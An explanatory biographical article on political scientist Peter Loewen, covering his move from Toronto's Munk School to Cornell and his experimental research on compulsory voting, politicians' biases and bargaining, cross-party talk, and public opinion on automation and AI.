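# Peter Loewen: political scientist, Munk School director and Cornell dean

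## Who is Peter Loewen, and how did he become a professor at Toronto?

Peter John Loewen is a Canadian political scientist who studies how politicians and citizens make decisions, mostly by running experiments. He is the Harold Tanner Dean of the College of Arts and Sciences at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York. He is also a professor in Cornell's Department of Government, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence (GPO-AI)* (2024), a web page about a 21-country survey he led. Cornell's trustees gave him a five-year term as dean from August 1, 2024, according to WHCU's local radio report *Cornell appoints new dean to College of Arts and Sciences*. He still held the post in early 2026, when he was teaching "Disagreement", a course covered in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Disagreements Are ‘At The Heart of a Healthy University’* (2026).

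Before joining Cornell, Loewen spent 14 years at the University of Toronto. He arrived as an assistant professor and left as director of the Munk School, the university's school of global affairs and public policy.

### A doctorate about method

Loewen earned a bachelor's degree in political science from Mount Allison University, in New Brunswick, in 2002 and a doctorate from the Université de Montréal in 2008. In Montréal he was also a research associate with the Canada Research Chair in Electoral Studies. He gave that affiliation when he testified before a House of Commons committee as a graduate student, according to openparliament.ca.

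His doctoral research was about the use of experiments in political science. He applied them to elections, electoral institutions and Canadian public opinion, and they have remained the common element in his work. Political science has no long tradition of experimenting. William & Mary's *Experimental Design Module*, a university teaching page, dates the growing popularity of experiments in such disciplines to roughly the past twenty years.

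The method he uses most in his later work is the survey experiment, in which randomly chosen groups of respondents get different wording or information. Suppose a city wants to know whether the price of a new bridge reduces residents' support for it. An ordinary poll could ask 1,000 people whether they support the bridge and whether they know what it will cost. Say 62 percent of those who don't know the cost support it, compared with 48 percent of those who do. The price may not explain that 14-point gap, because people who know the price probably follow local news more closely, and more of them may own homes and pay property tax. Either difference could make them less supportive whatever the bridge cost. A pollster can adjust for the differences that the questionnaire measured, but not for the others.

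In a survey experiment, a computer splits the 1,000 people at random. Half read a plain question about the bridge, and the other half read the same question with an extra sentence giving the cost as $300 a household. Homeowners, keen news readers and every other sort of person end up in both halves in roughly equal numbers, including sorts that nobody thought to ask about. If support again comes out at 62 and 48 percent, the extra sentence is the only systematic difference that could explain the gap. The halves can still differ by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large those differences are likely to be. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference in support is about 6 points, so a gap of 14 is very unlikely to be luck.

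Each respondent has two possible answers, Y₁ after reading the cost and Y₀ without reading it. The effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀, which nobody can observe because each person reads only one version. Random assignment lets the average answer in one half stand in for the missing answers in the other, so the difference between the two averages estimates the average effect. This substitution fails in the ordinary poll because people sorted themselves into informed and uninformed groups.

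The experiment measures the effect of reading one sentence in a questionnaire. Residents who hear about the cost for months, from neighbours and from politicians with a stake in the matter, might react differently. The standard objection to experiments, which the William & Mary module includes alongside the arguments for them, is that cause and effect in an experiment may not carry over to the outside world. One of Loewen's earliest studies partly addressed this objection by taking place during a real election.

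### Does making people vote make them learn?

*The Paradox of Compulsory Voting* (Milner, Loewen and Hicks, 2007) tested whether requiring people to vote makes them better informed. Turnout in Canadian federal elections had fallen from an average of about 75 percent in the decades after the Second World War to the low 60s by the 2000s, and compulsory voting was one proposed remedy. More than 20 democracies have some form of it, and it clearly raises turnout. Its advocates, notably the political scientist Arend Lijphart in a 1997 address, also expected it to produce better-informed citizens, because people who had to vote would learn about their options.

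Earlier researchers had mostly compared countries with and without compulsory voting, or followed migrants from one to the other, and found nothing conclusive. Milner and colleagues saw two flaws in such comparisons. Quizzes on Belgian and British politics may not be equally hard. Worse, the countries that adopt compulsory voting may be the ones whose citizens cared least to begin with, the same self-selection problem as in the bridge poll.

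So the researchers created the obligation themselves. They recruited students at Vanier College, an English-language junior college in Montreal, ahead of the Quebec provincial election of March 26, 2007. Students could earn $25 by completing two questionnaires about a month apart, one at each end of the campaign. A randomly chosen group also had to vote to get the money. The others did not know about this requirement, or that the study had to do with the election. Quebec's chief electoral officer agreed to verify who had voted, which that office had never done for researchers before. The second questionnaire had 23 questions on political knowledge, from the names of the party leaders to which party wanted to keep the freeze on tuition fees. It also asked how often the students followed the news and talked about current events.

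Students were randomly assigned different requirements, but everyone got the same questions. This makes the study a field experiment that used surveys to measure the results, though the reasoning from random groups to cause is the same as in the bridge example.

Of the 121 students who finished, 66 had to vote and 55 did not. Those who had to vote answered 43 percent of the knowledge questions correctly and the others 40 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups discussed politics equally often, between "rarely" and "sometimes". The only sign of an effect was in news consumption, which averaged 2.43 days a week among students who had to vote and 2.05 among the rest. That difference came entirely from students who had expected to vote anyway (2.69 days against 1.94). Among those who had not expected to vote, the people compulsory voting is meant to affect, the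 average was 1.29 days for students who had to vote and 2.40 for the others, though each group had only 12 students.

Loewen, Milner and Hicks summed up the findings as "little or no such effects" in the journal version, *Does Compulsory Voting Lead to More Informed and Engaged Citizens?* (2008), and that seems fair for the students as a whole. The averages and spreads in the 2007 paper imply a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on the knowledge gap, so a large effect is unlikely. For the reluctant students, the margin is about 20 points, so the study would not have detected an effect as large as two more correct answers out of 23. Milner and colleagues did not think that small numbers explained the missing effect, noting that the estimates for this group did not point in the expected direction. But with so few students, the direction of an estimate is weak evidence.

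The researchers handed out well over 1,000 recruiting forms and hoped to pick 200 students who did not expect to vote, but only 22 of the final 121 fitted that description. When they first invited 205 students to a classroom on their own campus, 55 came.

Dropout also weakened the randomisation. Among the students invited, 66 percent of those with no obligation took part, compared with 54 percent of those who had to vote, and the researchers then excluded members of the second group whose vote they could not confirm. The students who remained in that group may therefore have been keener. Keener students should know more, so this cannot easily explain why the obligation had no effect on knowledge. It could help explain the extra news reading, though the two groups had given similar answers on knowledge, news and discussion in the first questionnaire.

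Losing a promised $25 may also not feel like paying a fine. Psychologists have found that people try harder to keep money they already have than to get money they have yet to receive, and Milner and colleagues conceded that they had only approximated compulsion. They did not argue against compulsory voting, which may have other merits, but left it to advocates to produce evidence that it educates people. Later work by Dieter Stiers of KU Leuven in Belgium, reported in PsyPost's *Forcing people to vote doesn't make them more engaged citizens, study finds*, points the same way, though Stiers also said the claim is hard to test.

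Loewen was pleased with how quickly the article got into print. In his blog post *Compulsory Voting and Voter Knowledge*, Loewen (2008) attributed the speed partly to the journal's editors and partly to "the clarity and simplicity of experimental work".

### Why vote at all?

He next asked why people vote at all. If a victory for your party is worth $1,000 to you, and the chance that your ballot decides the election is one in a million, your expected gain from voting is a tenth of a cent. The time and effort of getting to the polling station outweigh that. Political scientists write this as p × B < C, where p is the chance of casting the deciding vote, B the benefit of winning and C the cost of voting. By this reasoning almost nobody should vote, yet most people do. Political scientists have often amended the theory by adding a sense of duty.

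In *Affinity, Antipathy and Political Participation* (2010), Loewen proposed that people also vote because of how an election affects others, and that they care more about the supporters of some parties than of others. Concern for others could matter so much because an election affects so many people. Suppose ten million other people would each gain $1,000, and you value each of their gains at a thousandth of your own. Multiplied by the same one-in-a-million chance, their gains are worth $10 to you, which may well outweigh the effort of walking to the polls.

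To measure such concern, Loewen put a series of dictator games into an online survey of more than 2,000 Canadians. In a dictator game, one player receives some money and decides alone how much of it to share with another. Loewen used people's treatment of supporters of different parties to gauge whom they cared about, and these choices helped predict who voted even after he allowed for several of the usual explanations. The games are a cleverer measure than asking people how much they care. But unlike the Montreal study's finding, this one is not experimental, because nobody assigned people their feelings about other parties. People who feel strongly about partisans, for or against, may also be people who follow politics closely and would have voted anyway.

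### Toronto

Loewen was at Toronto by the time that article appeared in September 2010. In the summer of 2008, he had written on his blog that he had defended his doctorate and would start at the University of British Columbia in August (Loewen 2008). He held postdoctoral fellowships there and at the University of California, San Diego, where he wrote a working paper with Christopher Dawes and James Fowler on voting and concern for others.

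When the Munk School (2021) announced Loewen's appointment as its director, it reported that he had joined the political science department at the University of Toronto Mississauga, one of the university's three campuses, as an assistant professor in 2010. He received tenure and promotion to associate professor in 2015 and became a full professor in 2018, according to the announcement. But in a short first-person biography, the EITM Institute's *Peter Loewen*, he wrote that he "was tenured in 2016". One year could be when the decision was made and the other when it took effect, but that is a guess.

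In July 2023 he became the Robert Vipond Distinguished Professor in Democracy. The University of Toronto (2023) announced that he would hold the title until June 2028, under a programme for scholars pre-eminent in their field. He left for Cornell about a year later.

The Munk School's biographical page, *Peter Loewen*, lists visiting positions at the Melbourne School of Government, Princeton's Center for the Study of Democratic Politics and Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), as well as a distinguished visitorship at Tel Aviv University's Institute for Advanced Study. CASBS's *Peter Loewen* dates the Stanford fellowship to 2018–19. King's College London's *Peter Loewen* adds a visiting professorship there. At Toronto, Loewen founded a research lab, PEARL, and served as an associate director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology and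 society.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | Postdoctoral fellow, University of British Columbia and UC San Diego |
| 2010 | Assistant professor of political science, University of Toronto Mississauga |
| 2013–2016 | Director, Centre for the Study of the United States, Munk School |
| 2015 | Associate professor, with tenure (2016 by his own account) |
| 2016–2018 | Director, School of Public Policy and Governance, University of Toronto, until its merger into the present Munk School |
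| 2018 | Full professor |
| 2018–2019 | Fellow, Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, Stanford |
| 2020–2022 | Distinguished visitor, Institute for Advanced Study, Tel Aviv University |
| November 2021–2024 | Director, Munk School (term originally to June 2026) |
| July 2023–2024 | Robert Vipond Distinguished Professor in Democracy, University of Toronto |
| Since August 2024 | Harold Tanner Dean, College of Arts and Sciences, Cornell University |

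## What did he found PEARL to study, and what did its research find?

Loewen was the founding director of PEARL, the Policy, Elections and Representation Lab at the Munk School. According to the Munk School's *PEARL asks four big questions*, the lab's researchers ask how individuals make political decisions, how politicians make policy and represent citizens, how technology is changing politics, and how COVID-19 affected political life. They mostly combine surveys with experiments, which they run in the field, in a laboratory or within the questionnaire, and they also analyse texts, administrative records and social media posts. Their partners have included the Canadian Election Study and the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet.

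Neither the Munk School's description of the lab nor the University of Toronto's *Research Labs* gives a founding year. PEARL existed by August 23, 2021, when it joined McGill University in a project on false information in that year's federal election (Munk School, *PEARL Lab and teams with McGill University’s Media Ecosystem Observatory*, 2021). Loewen still led it in January 2024, when Slinger's *Postdoctoral Fellowship* (2024) advertised for a researcher who could program survey experiments. Eric Merkley, a Toronto political scientist who studies polarisation, now directs the lab, according to the University of Toronto's *Eric Merkley*.

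Three studies Loewen co-wrote show the kind of work he did on the first two of PEARL's questions, though none is clearly a PEARL project. Two were international collaborations, and the third was a smaller study with Merkley and Eran Amsalem, which the Munk School lists among its research without crediting the lab. All three are about how much political behaviour depends on things a purely rational person would ignore, such as the wording of a problem or the party another person supports.

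### Do politicians reason better than voters?

Many theories in political science assume that politicians are more strategic than the citizens who elect them. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues tested that assumption on sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017). They gave politicians and ordinary citizens the same four problems, on which people tend to make errors in reasoning. The politicians answered in two rounds of interviews, in 2014 and 2015, and the citizens answered online.

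One problem was about a deadly disease that, in the classic version by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One group of respondents chooses between a programme that saves 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second group reads the same options described as deaths: either 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. The outcomes are identical, so the wording should make no difference.

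The wording of the options made a large difference to both politicians and citizens. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 41 percent of politicians and 36 percent of citizens took the gamble. When they were described in terms of deaths, 80 percent of politicians and 71 percent of citizens did, according to the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*. Only 154 politicians took part, but a 39-point difference among them is very unlikely to be due to chance.

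Politicians and citizens differed most on a problem about sunk costs, meaning money already spent that cannot be recovered. The usual advice is to ignore such costs and consider only what further spending will achieve. Respondents read that a government had put $500 million into a loan programme for small businesses and expected all of it back. After five years, the programme was short by either $50 million or $200 million. Officials wanted another $100 million to run it for one more year, and projected that this would recover both the shortfall and the new money. Among 382 politicians, 84 percent would vote for the extension, compared with 71 percent of 4,415 citizens.

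Sheffer and colleagues concluded that politicians have a stronger tendency to stay committed to a losing investment. But if the officials' projection is right, the government spends $100 million on the extension and gets back $150 million or $300 million, so someone who believed the projection could vote yes while ignoring the past losses entirely. Every respondent also read about some loss, so the study didn't measure how many people would fund the programme without one. And 86 percent of politicians backed the extension after the small loss and 81 percent after the large one, a difference that could be chance, whereas support should have been higher after the large loss if past losses were driving the votes.

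Politicians may trust officials' projections more than citizens do. They may also like government programmes more, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 81 percent of the politicians who were sceptical of government intervention in the economy also voted yes.

The two groups hardly differed on the remaining problems. In one, respondents chose between two economic plans, and the researchers randomly described one of them as existing policy. 67 percent of politicians and 64 percent of citizens chose the plan with that label, compared with the 50 percent expected on average if the label had no effect. The three-point gap is within the margin of error, although Sheffer and colleagues reported that politicians stick more closely to the status quo. The gap also came mostly from Canada, where the figures were 76 and 60 percent. In Belgium, the figure for citizens was one point higher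 than for politicians.

In the last problem, participants could choose $10 million for a community centre in six months or more money after two years. Politicians wanted an average of $14.3 million to wait and citizens $14.6 million, again too small a difference to distinguish. These averages exclude people who gave inconsistent answers, about 30 percent of politicians and half of citizens. Politicians were more consistent, although answering in an interview may have made them more careful.

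There is good evidence that politicians make the same mistakes as other people, but little that they make them more often. Comparing politicians with citizens is also less reliable than comparing two wordings, because researchers can't randomly assign people to hold office. Matching citizens to politicians by age and gender changed little. Some samples were lopsided. Of the 46 Canadian federal MPs who took part in 2015, 27 were New Democrats, whose party held a third of the seats.

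### How would a politician split €1,000?

Much of politicians' work is bargaining. In *How Do Politicians Bargain?*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2023) asked 1,109 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States to play the ultimatum game. It resembles the dictator game that Loewen had used to study voting, except that the second player can refuse the offer. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had tried the ultimatum game with sitting politicians before.

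Suppose you have €1,000 to split and you offer the other player €300. If they accept, you keep €700. If they refuse, you both get nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept even €1, and if you knew that, you would offer no more. In earlier studies, though, the most common offer was an even split and the average was about 40 percent. Players often turned down offers below 20 or 30 percent because they would rather lose money than accept a share they found unfair.

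Each politician stated an offer and a demand, the lowest amount he or she would accept from the other player. The money was imaginary, because paying politicians could be unethical and in some places illegal. The researchers randomly varied whether the other player was a citizen or a fellow politician, and whether that person was on the politician's own side or the opposing one. The comparisons between parties include only about 827 politicians, mostly because many American local officials had no party or were paired with someone who had none.

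| Other player | Average offer (of 1,000) | Average demand (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen who supports the politician's party | 643 | 171 |
| Citizen who supports an opposing party | 527 | 276 |
| Politician from the same party | 505 | 294 |
| Politician from an opposing party | 449 | 343 |

With these averages, a politician would offer a rival €449, and the rival would accept because that is €106 above their minimum of €343. Two colleagues from the same party would also reach a deal, but the offer would be €211 more than necessary.

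Overall, politicians offered their own side about €86 more than the other side and demanded about €75 less. They favored their own side in all five countries, though the gap in offers ranged from €58 in the United States (where the currency was dollars) to €160 in Germany. This is the study's firmest result. It is less certain that the participants represent their legislatures as a whole, since 85 percent of members took part in the Walloon Parliament but only 10 percent in the German Bundestag. Fewer than 4 percent of the invited American officials took part.

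Party made about twice as much difference when the other player was a citizen as when the other player was a fellow politician. Sheffer and colleagues suggested that legislatures teach politicians how to work together. That may be true, but this difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance for offers, and further short for demands. The researchers also had no record of how the same people bargained before they entered politics.

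They also suggested that politicians were generous towards supporters because politicians depend on their votes. Yet the instructions said the other player would never learn who had made the offer, so it could not win anyone's vote. The politicians may have acted out of habit, or may have doubted the instructions.

The researchers also saw a kind of political expertise in the way politicians adjusted to the other player's party. That seems at odds with their earlier finding that politicians reason no better than anyone else. Ordinary Canadians also treated supporters of different parties differently in Loewen's dictator games, so adjusting to party isn't obviously a professional skill.

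The study was part of POLPOP, an international project led by Stefaan Walgrave of the University of Antwerp. The organisation CivicPulse ran the American survey. The authors thanked John McAndrews, whom the Munk School's *Policy, Elections & Representation Lab* (PEARL) identifies as its managing director, so the lab may have helped.

### Do hypothetical choices predict conduct in office?

The politicians in the ultimatum game were dividing an imaginary €1,000, so they lost nothing by being generous. Sheffer and colleagues answered this objection by citing earlier experiments that had found little or no difference between real and imaginary money in the game. But those experiments did not use politicians, who may have more reason than most people to look generous in front of a researcher. The politicians' average offer of 54 percent, well above what other people usually offer, is therefore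 hard to interpret, especially because the study had no citizens play the same version.

The game also ends after one offer, whereas legislators deal with the same colleagues for years, can trade a vote today for a favour next month, and often have to follow their party's line. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledged that this limits what their results can show about real bargaining. They chose a game because politicians pick which real negotiations to enter, which would bring back the self-selection problem of the bridge poll, and because many other researchers have used the same game. Those are good reasons to trust the comparison inside the game. But the study did not compare each politician's answers with their record of votes or negotiations, which researchers would need to do to find out whether the game predicts behaviour outside it.

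David Victor, one of the researchers on an earlier bargaining experiment with policy elites, drew a bolder conclusion from similar evidence. In *Seasoned policymakers drive the fairest bargain of all* (2014), a University of California news release about that experiment, he argued that a concern for fairness helps explain deadlock in climate negotiations. He said scholars had tended to dismiss countries' complaints about fairness as "cheap talk" and had advised governments to make offers that the experiment suggested others would reject. His argument is plausible, but the result may not carry over to climate summits, where diplomats answer to governments and bargain over many things at once.

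The sunk-cost problem included a test of whether political pressure changes the answers. Some respondents read that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote. Among politicians, 81 percent supported the extension under that pressure and 86 percent without it, a difference that could again be chance. The pressure was imaginary, though, so this was a weak test of how politicians respond to real pressure.

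Some evidence links what politicians tell researchers to what they do. Lucas, Sheffer and Loewen (2024) found that politicians' ideas about how democracy should work are related to how they divide their time as representatives. But a question about democratic representation is much closer to a politician's daily work than a question about splitting €1,000 with a stranger. The party bias probably runs in the same direction in real politics, where politicians have more reasons to favour their own side, but its size could be quite different.

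### Does talking to the other side reduce hostility?

The third study is about citizens. In *Does Talking to the Other Side Reduce Inter-party Hostility?*, Amsalem, Merkley and Loewen (2022) asked whether Canadians who discuss politics with people of different parties and views feel less affective polarisation, which is dislike and distrust of other parties' supporters. They used one survey of 3,596 people, another that questioned 3,408 people twice, and a third sample of 2,005.

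In all three, people who talked politics with a mixed group, whether online or face to face, were less hostile than people who talked only with the like-minded. The difference ranged from 0.09 to 0.76 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. On a 100-point hostility scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be from about 2 points, which is barely noticeable, to 19, which is a lot.

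Self-selection is a problem here too, because people who detest another party probably avoid talking to its supporters. Questioning people twice helps researchers work out whether the dislike or the avoidance came first, but something else could still have caused both.

For the third sample, the researchers used an instrumental variable, something that makes mixed conversations more likely but affects hostility in no other way. If an office assigned desks at random, for example, workers seated beside supporters of another party would talk to them more. If those workers also became less hostile than their colleagues, the conversations would be a likely cause. The method fails if the instrument affects hostility in some other way, and researchers usually cannot prove that it doesn't.

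Experiments offer stronger evidence, because the researchers decide who talks to whom. Stecula and Levendusky brought Democrats and Republicans together in the United States. Hostility fell substantially among those who discussed politics across party lines, compared with people who discussed politics with their own side or talked about something else. In another experiment, described in CIVICA's *Bridging the divide*, the effect of a conversation with someone from another party lasted at least three months. Together, these results and the Canadian findings make it likely that such conversations reduce hostility, but not that they reduce it by close to 0.76 standard deviations. Researchers still disagree about whether people should confront their political differences or avoid them, according to *The role of topic choice in cross-partisan conversations*.

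## What did he find about public attitudes to AI, and what does he say about AI and democracy?

Loewen also pursued PEARL's question about technology and politics at the Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI), which brings together researchers from different fields. When he was an associate director there, his SRI profile listed among his interests how governments can handle disruptive technology and benefit from it. SRI funded one of his experiments on automation and ran GPO-AI, his 21-country survey, with PEARL.

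### Who fears automation?

In May and June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, Loewen and Benjamin Allen Stevens surveyed 1,995 Canadians for the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank. They reported in *Automation, AI and Anxiety* (2019) that people regularly underestimated how exposed their own jobs were to automation, so the need to retrain would often come as a shock.

Only 25 percent of Canadians expected machines to be doing their job within ten years, according to the University of Toronto's *How can governments prepare for the future of work?*. Loewen contrasted this with the 93 percent of jobs that include at least one task that existing technology performs as well as the top quarter of people. The two figures are compatible, since a bookkeeper whose software does the arithmetic can still reasonably expect to have a job in ten years because the job has other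 parts. Loewen and Stevens also set out to compare each person's expectations with how exposed that person's own occupation is to automation, which is a better test.

People who feared losing jobs to automation were more likely to hold populist and nativist views, according to *Automation, AI and Anxiety*, the Munk School's summary of the report. Even so, Canadians preferred retraining to cutting immigration. Loewen and Stevens also found no clear link between fear of job loss and how people planned to vote in that year's federal election. The fear could lead to populist views or result from them, since someone who already distrusts business leaders may therefore expect to be replaced by a machine.

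### Does it matter how people hear about automation?

*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether information changes opinions. In a March 2022 survey, the researchers described a manufacturer's new computer technology in three ways to 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. (The national totals they give add up to 7,924.)

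A sixth of the respondents read something like a news story in which an employee of 20 years called the change "devastating" and predicted that up to 150 people would lose their jobs and the rest would have to accept lower wages. Another sixth read a neutral paragraph about lower production costs, possibly lower prices, and some jobs gained and others lost. The remaining two-thirds saw four tables with specific numbers for prices, jobs and wages before and after the change. All of them rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the company's decision was fair.

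The average rating was 3.23 for the news story, 3.68 for the neutral paragraph and 3.37 for the tables. Magistro and colleagues concluded that people find automation fairer when they learn about its benefits as well as its costs. That is probably part of the explanation, but the news story also included a distressed worker and the neutral paragraph did not, so some of the 0.45-point gap may be a reaction to the worker. It's also unclear whether the benefits raised the ratings or the bad news lowered them, because no group rated the decision without reading about either. In their earlier plan for the study, *Automation and AI Research Project*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues treated the neutral paragraph as the control. With that as the control, the same result would mean that alarming coverage makes automation seem less fair.

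The tables formed a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of a scenario randomly and independently to estimate the effect of each. Price had the largest effect. The average rating was 3.52 when the product's price fell by half and 3.19 when it stayed the same.

Jobs affected the rating less than price did. Halving the price raised it by 0.33 points, from 3.19 to 3.52. The firm in the tables started with 400 workers, half of them high-skilled. In the best case for jobs, it gained 150 high-skilled workers and lost 50 low-skilled ones, which raised the rating at the halved price only from 3.52 to 3.60. In the worst case, it lost 150 low-skilled workers and gained nobody, which lowered the rating at the original price from 3.19 to 3.09. A swing of 250 jobs therefore changed the rating by about 0.18 points.

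Respondents may have cared more about prices because everyone buys things, while few of them worked in a factory like the one described. Outside a survey, people could easily care more about jobs, because they notice when a local plant lays off 150 workers but may never learn that automation made their phone cheaper.

The three descriptions made no detectable difference to which government policies people wanted. In every group, retraining was the most popular of eight options, and restrictions on trade and on skilled immigration were the least popular. Magistro and colleagues took this to mean that policy preferences are hard to shift. But the test was limited, because all three groups had read about job losses and so had the same reason to favour retraining. The research plan's draft question on retraining also didn't mention cost. Like the residents who read the plain question about the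 bridge, people may be less keen if they are told the cost.

### Complementers and substituters

In November 2023 the team, which by then included R. Michael Alvarez of Caltech, surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians through the polling company YouGov. In *Mapping the Mindsets*, Magistro (2026) listed three journal articles and a *Foreign Affairs* essay that resulted from the survey.

*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (2025), by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, compares AI with offshoring, the movement of work to other countries. The researchers again varied prices and jobs at random, and respondents again cared at least as much about prices as about jobs. This makes the 2022 result more convincing, because the sample was different and the scenarios involved generative AI. Respondents, especially Democrats, also preferred AI to offshoring.

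Another article is about what people expect AI to do to the economy. Its preprint, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez, Bonikowski and Loewen, used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers. Someone who expects AI to replace workers, cut wages and reduce hiring, for example, is grouped with people who gave similar answers, whatever their age or income.

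The researchers identified four groups. "Complementers" expect AI to make workers more capable, "substituters" expect it to replace them, sceptics doubt that it will have the effects people predict, and a fourth group is unsure. Substituters were more likely to want immigration restrictions, taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI, according to Magistro. Complementers were more likely to want education and retraining, and in the United States they leaned towards the Democrats.

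The preprint concludes that politicians could easily exploit these divisions. That may be right, but the survey recorded opinion at only one moment, and people may take their view of AI from their party instead of choosing a party that suits their view. If so, the pattern could change quickly when party leaders change their position. In Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, Magistro said that attitudes to AI are "still very malleable". Magistro, Borwein and Alvarez now have a grant to track these attitudes over two years. Loewen is not named as a researcher on that project.

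Retraining is popular with both parties in the *Foreign Affairs* essay, but Republicans' most popular policy is restricting immigration. In a copy of the essay reposted under Eric Vandenbroeck's name, support for retraining averages about 4 out of 5 overall, and Republican support for restricting immigration also averages 4.0. These figures don't quite match Northeastern's report that, according to the essay, people in both countries ranked retraining first regardless of party.

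### What did 21 countries think in 2023?

GPO-AI covered much more of the world. In October and November 2023, a team led by Loewen collected 23,882 responses in 12 languages, with more than 1,000 from each country, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI/PEARL joint project explores global public opinion on AI* (2024). The researchers recruited people in proportions that matched census figures for characteristics such as age and gender. In April 2024, before the Schwartz Reisman Institute had released the full report, Stanford University's AI Index, a widely read annual collection of data on AI, used some of the results about ChatGPT and people's worries over jobs and privacy.

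Half of respondents supported the development of AI, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI*. People in China, India, Indonesia and Kenya were particularly positive, and people in France, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom were the most negative. Even so, most Americans were neutral, according to Voronoi's *How 21 Countries View Artificial Intelligence*, a chart of the survey's results.

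The 50 percent is not an estimate for the world's population. The survey averaged about 1,140 responses per country, so Chile counts about as much as India unless the researchers weighted the results by population.

About 73 percent of respondents felt they understood what AI was, but only 30 percent had heard of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Sixty-three percent had heard of ChatGPT, which was then about a year old. SRI reports average usage of 40 percent and says 53 percent of users used it daily or weekly. It is unclear from SRI's summary whether the 40 percent refers to everyone surveyed, which would make about 21 percent of all respondents regular users, or only to people who had heard of ChatGPT, which would make the share about 13 percent.

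Most surprisingly, technology companies were the preferred choice to regulate AI, yet when asked directly, only 21 percent of respondents said they trusted those companies to regulate themselves.

Both results can be true. Suppose 1,000 people choose a regulator from a list, and 300 pick technology companies, 250 their government, 250 an international body and 200 a group of scientists. The companies come first with 30 percent, although 700 people wanted someone else. Some of the 300 may also have picked the companies only because the companies understand the technology, and would still want an outsider to check their work. If 90 of them felt that way and nobody else trusted the companies to regulate themselves, 210 people, or 21 percent, would answer yes to the second question.

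These numbers are invented, and SRI's summary gives neither the wording of the two questions nor the size of the companies' lead. But other research supports the same explanation. People trust neither technology companies nor governments to regulate AI effectively on their own, according to an author's copy of Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*. So the companies' first place does not show public support for leaving AI to the industry. The other 79 percent may include people who were unsure as well as people who said no.

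The usual margin of error for a percentage p from n randomly chosen people is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 50 percent of 1,000 people, that is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 3 points. If 50 percent of those surveyed in a country support AI, true support could plausibly be 47 to 53 percent. The margin for the difference between two such countries is about 4.4 points.

For GPO-AI, these margins are only a guide because the formula assumes that participants were selected at random. A quota sample can include the right number of women in their thirties but still misrepresent them if those who agree to answer surveys are more comfortable with technology than other women their age. Recruiting more respondents like them would shrink the calculated margin without correcting that error.

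### Has the public become more worried?

The results date from late 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since then. A larger survey, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), seems at first to show that attitudes have become more negative. In the typical country, more people were mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited, and in no country surveyed were more than three in ten mainly excited.

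| | GPO-AI | Pew Research Center |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October–November 2023 | January–June 2025 |
| Countries | 21 | 25, including 17 of the GPO-AI countries |
| Subject of the question | Developing AI | Growing use of AI in daily life |
| Result | 50% support it | 34% more concerned than excited, 42% equally concerned and excited, 16% more excited |
| How the countries are combined | Overall figure for respondents | Median country for each answer |

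The two results measure different attitudes, so one person can give both answers. Someone who thinks AI will help doctors but worries about their children's jobs might support developing it and also feel more concerned than excited.

The two surveys also covered different countries. Pew did not survey China, one of the most enthusiastic countries in GPO-AI, but it did survey Greece, where about half of adults were mainly concerned. Even results from the same country are hard to compare. Brazil had one of the largest shares of people with a "very positive" view in GPO-AI, according to Voronoi, but about half of Brazilians told Pew in face-to-face interviews that they were more concerned than excited. Brazilians may have changed their minds in the roughly 18 months between the surveys, but the different questions and samples could also explain the contrast.

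Pew Research Center found that in the median country, 55 percent of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI and 32 percent did not. These results don't update the 21 percent figure either, because Pew asked about governments, not companies.

Measuring a trend requires putting the same questions to similar samples year after year, and Brookings pointed out that there is little such data on AI. In June 2026, GZERO Media (2026) reported a more recent poll that used yet another question. Just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

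### What does Loewen himself say?

Loewen's public comments on AI have mostly been about work and elections. In a 2024 episode of the University of Toronto's *What Now? AI* podcast, he argued that AI takes the human touch out of politics. He said people still dislike the idea that "it might be a machine that we're talking to". He thought it would be far worse if they also couldn't tell whether a message really came from the campaign. People would then go from feeling uneasy to "feeling like this thing is corrupted".

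Loewen was describing two problems that need different solutions. A law requiring campaigns to label their chatbots would tell voters who was talking to them, but it would not make voters like talking to a machine. His prediction about which problem is worse is plausible, but he made it in an interview and it is not a research finding. Researchers could test it with his own method by randomly telling voters that a message came from a volunteer, a campaign's chatbot, or a chatbot of unknown origin, and then asking all of them how much they trusted the election.

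Loewen has argued since 2019 that governments should prepare people for automation before they lose their jobs. He also co-wrote a December 2024 opinion piece that compared AI with globalisation, which brought growth but also job losses that fed support for populist parties. In *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2024) called for retraining, spending on education, and regulation aimed at specific problems.

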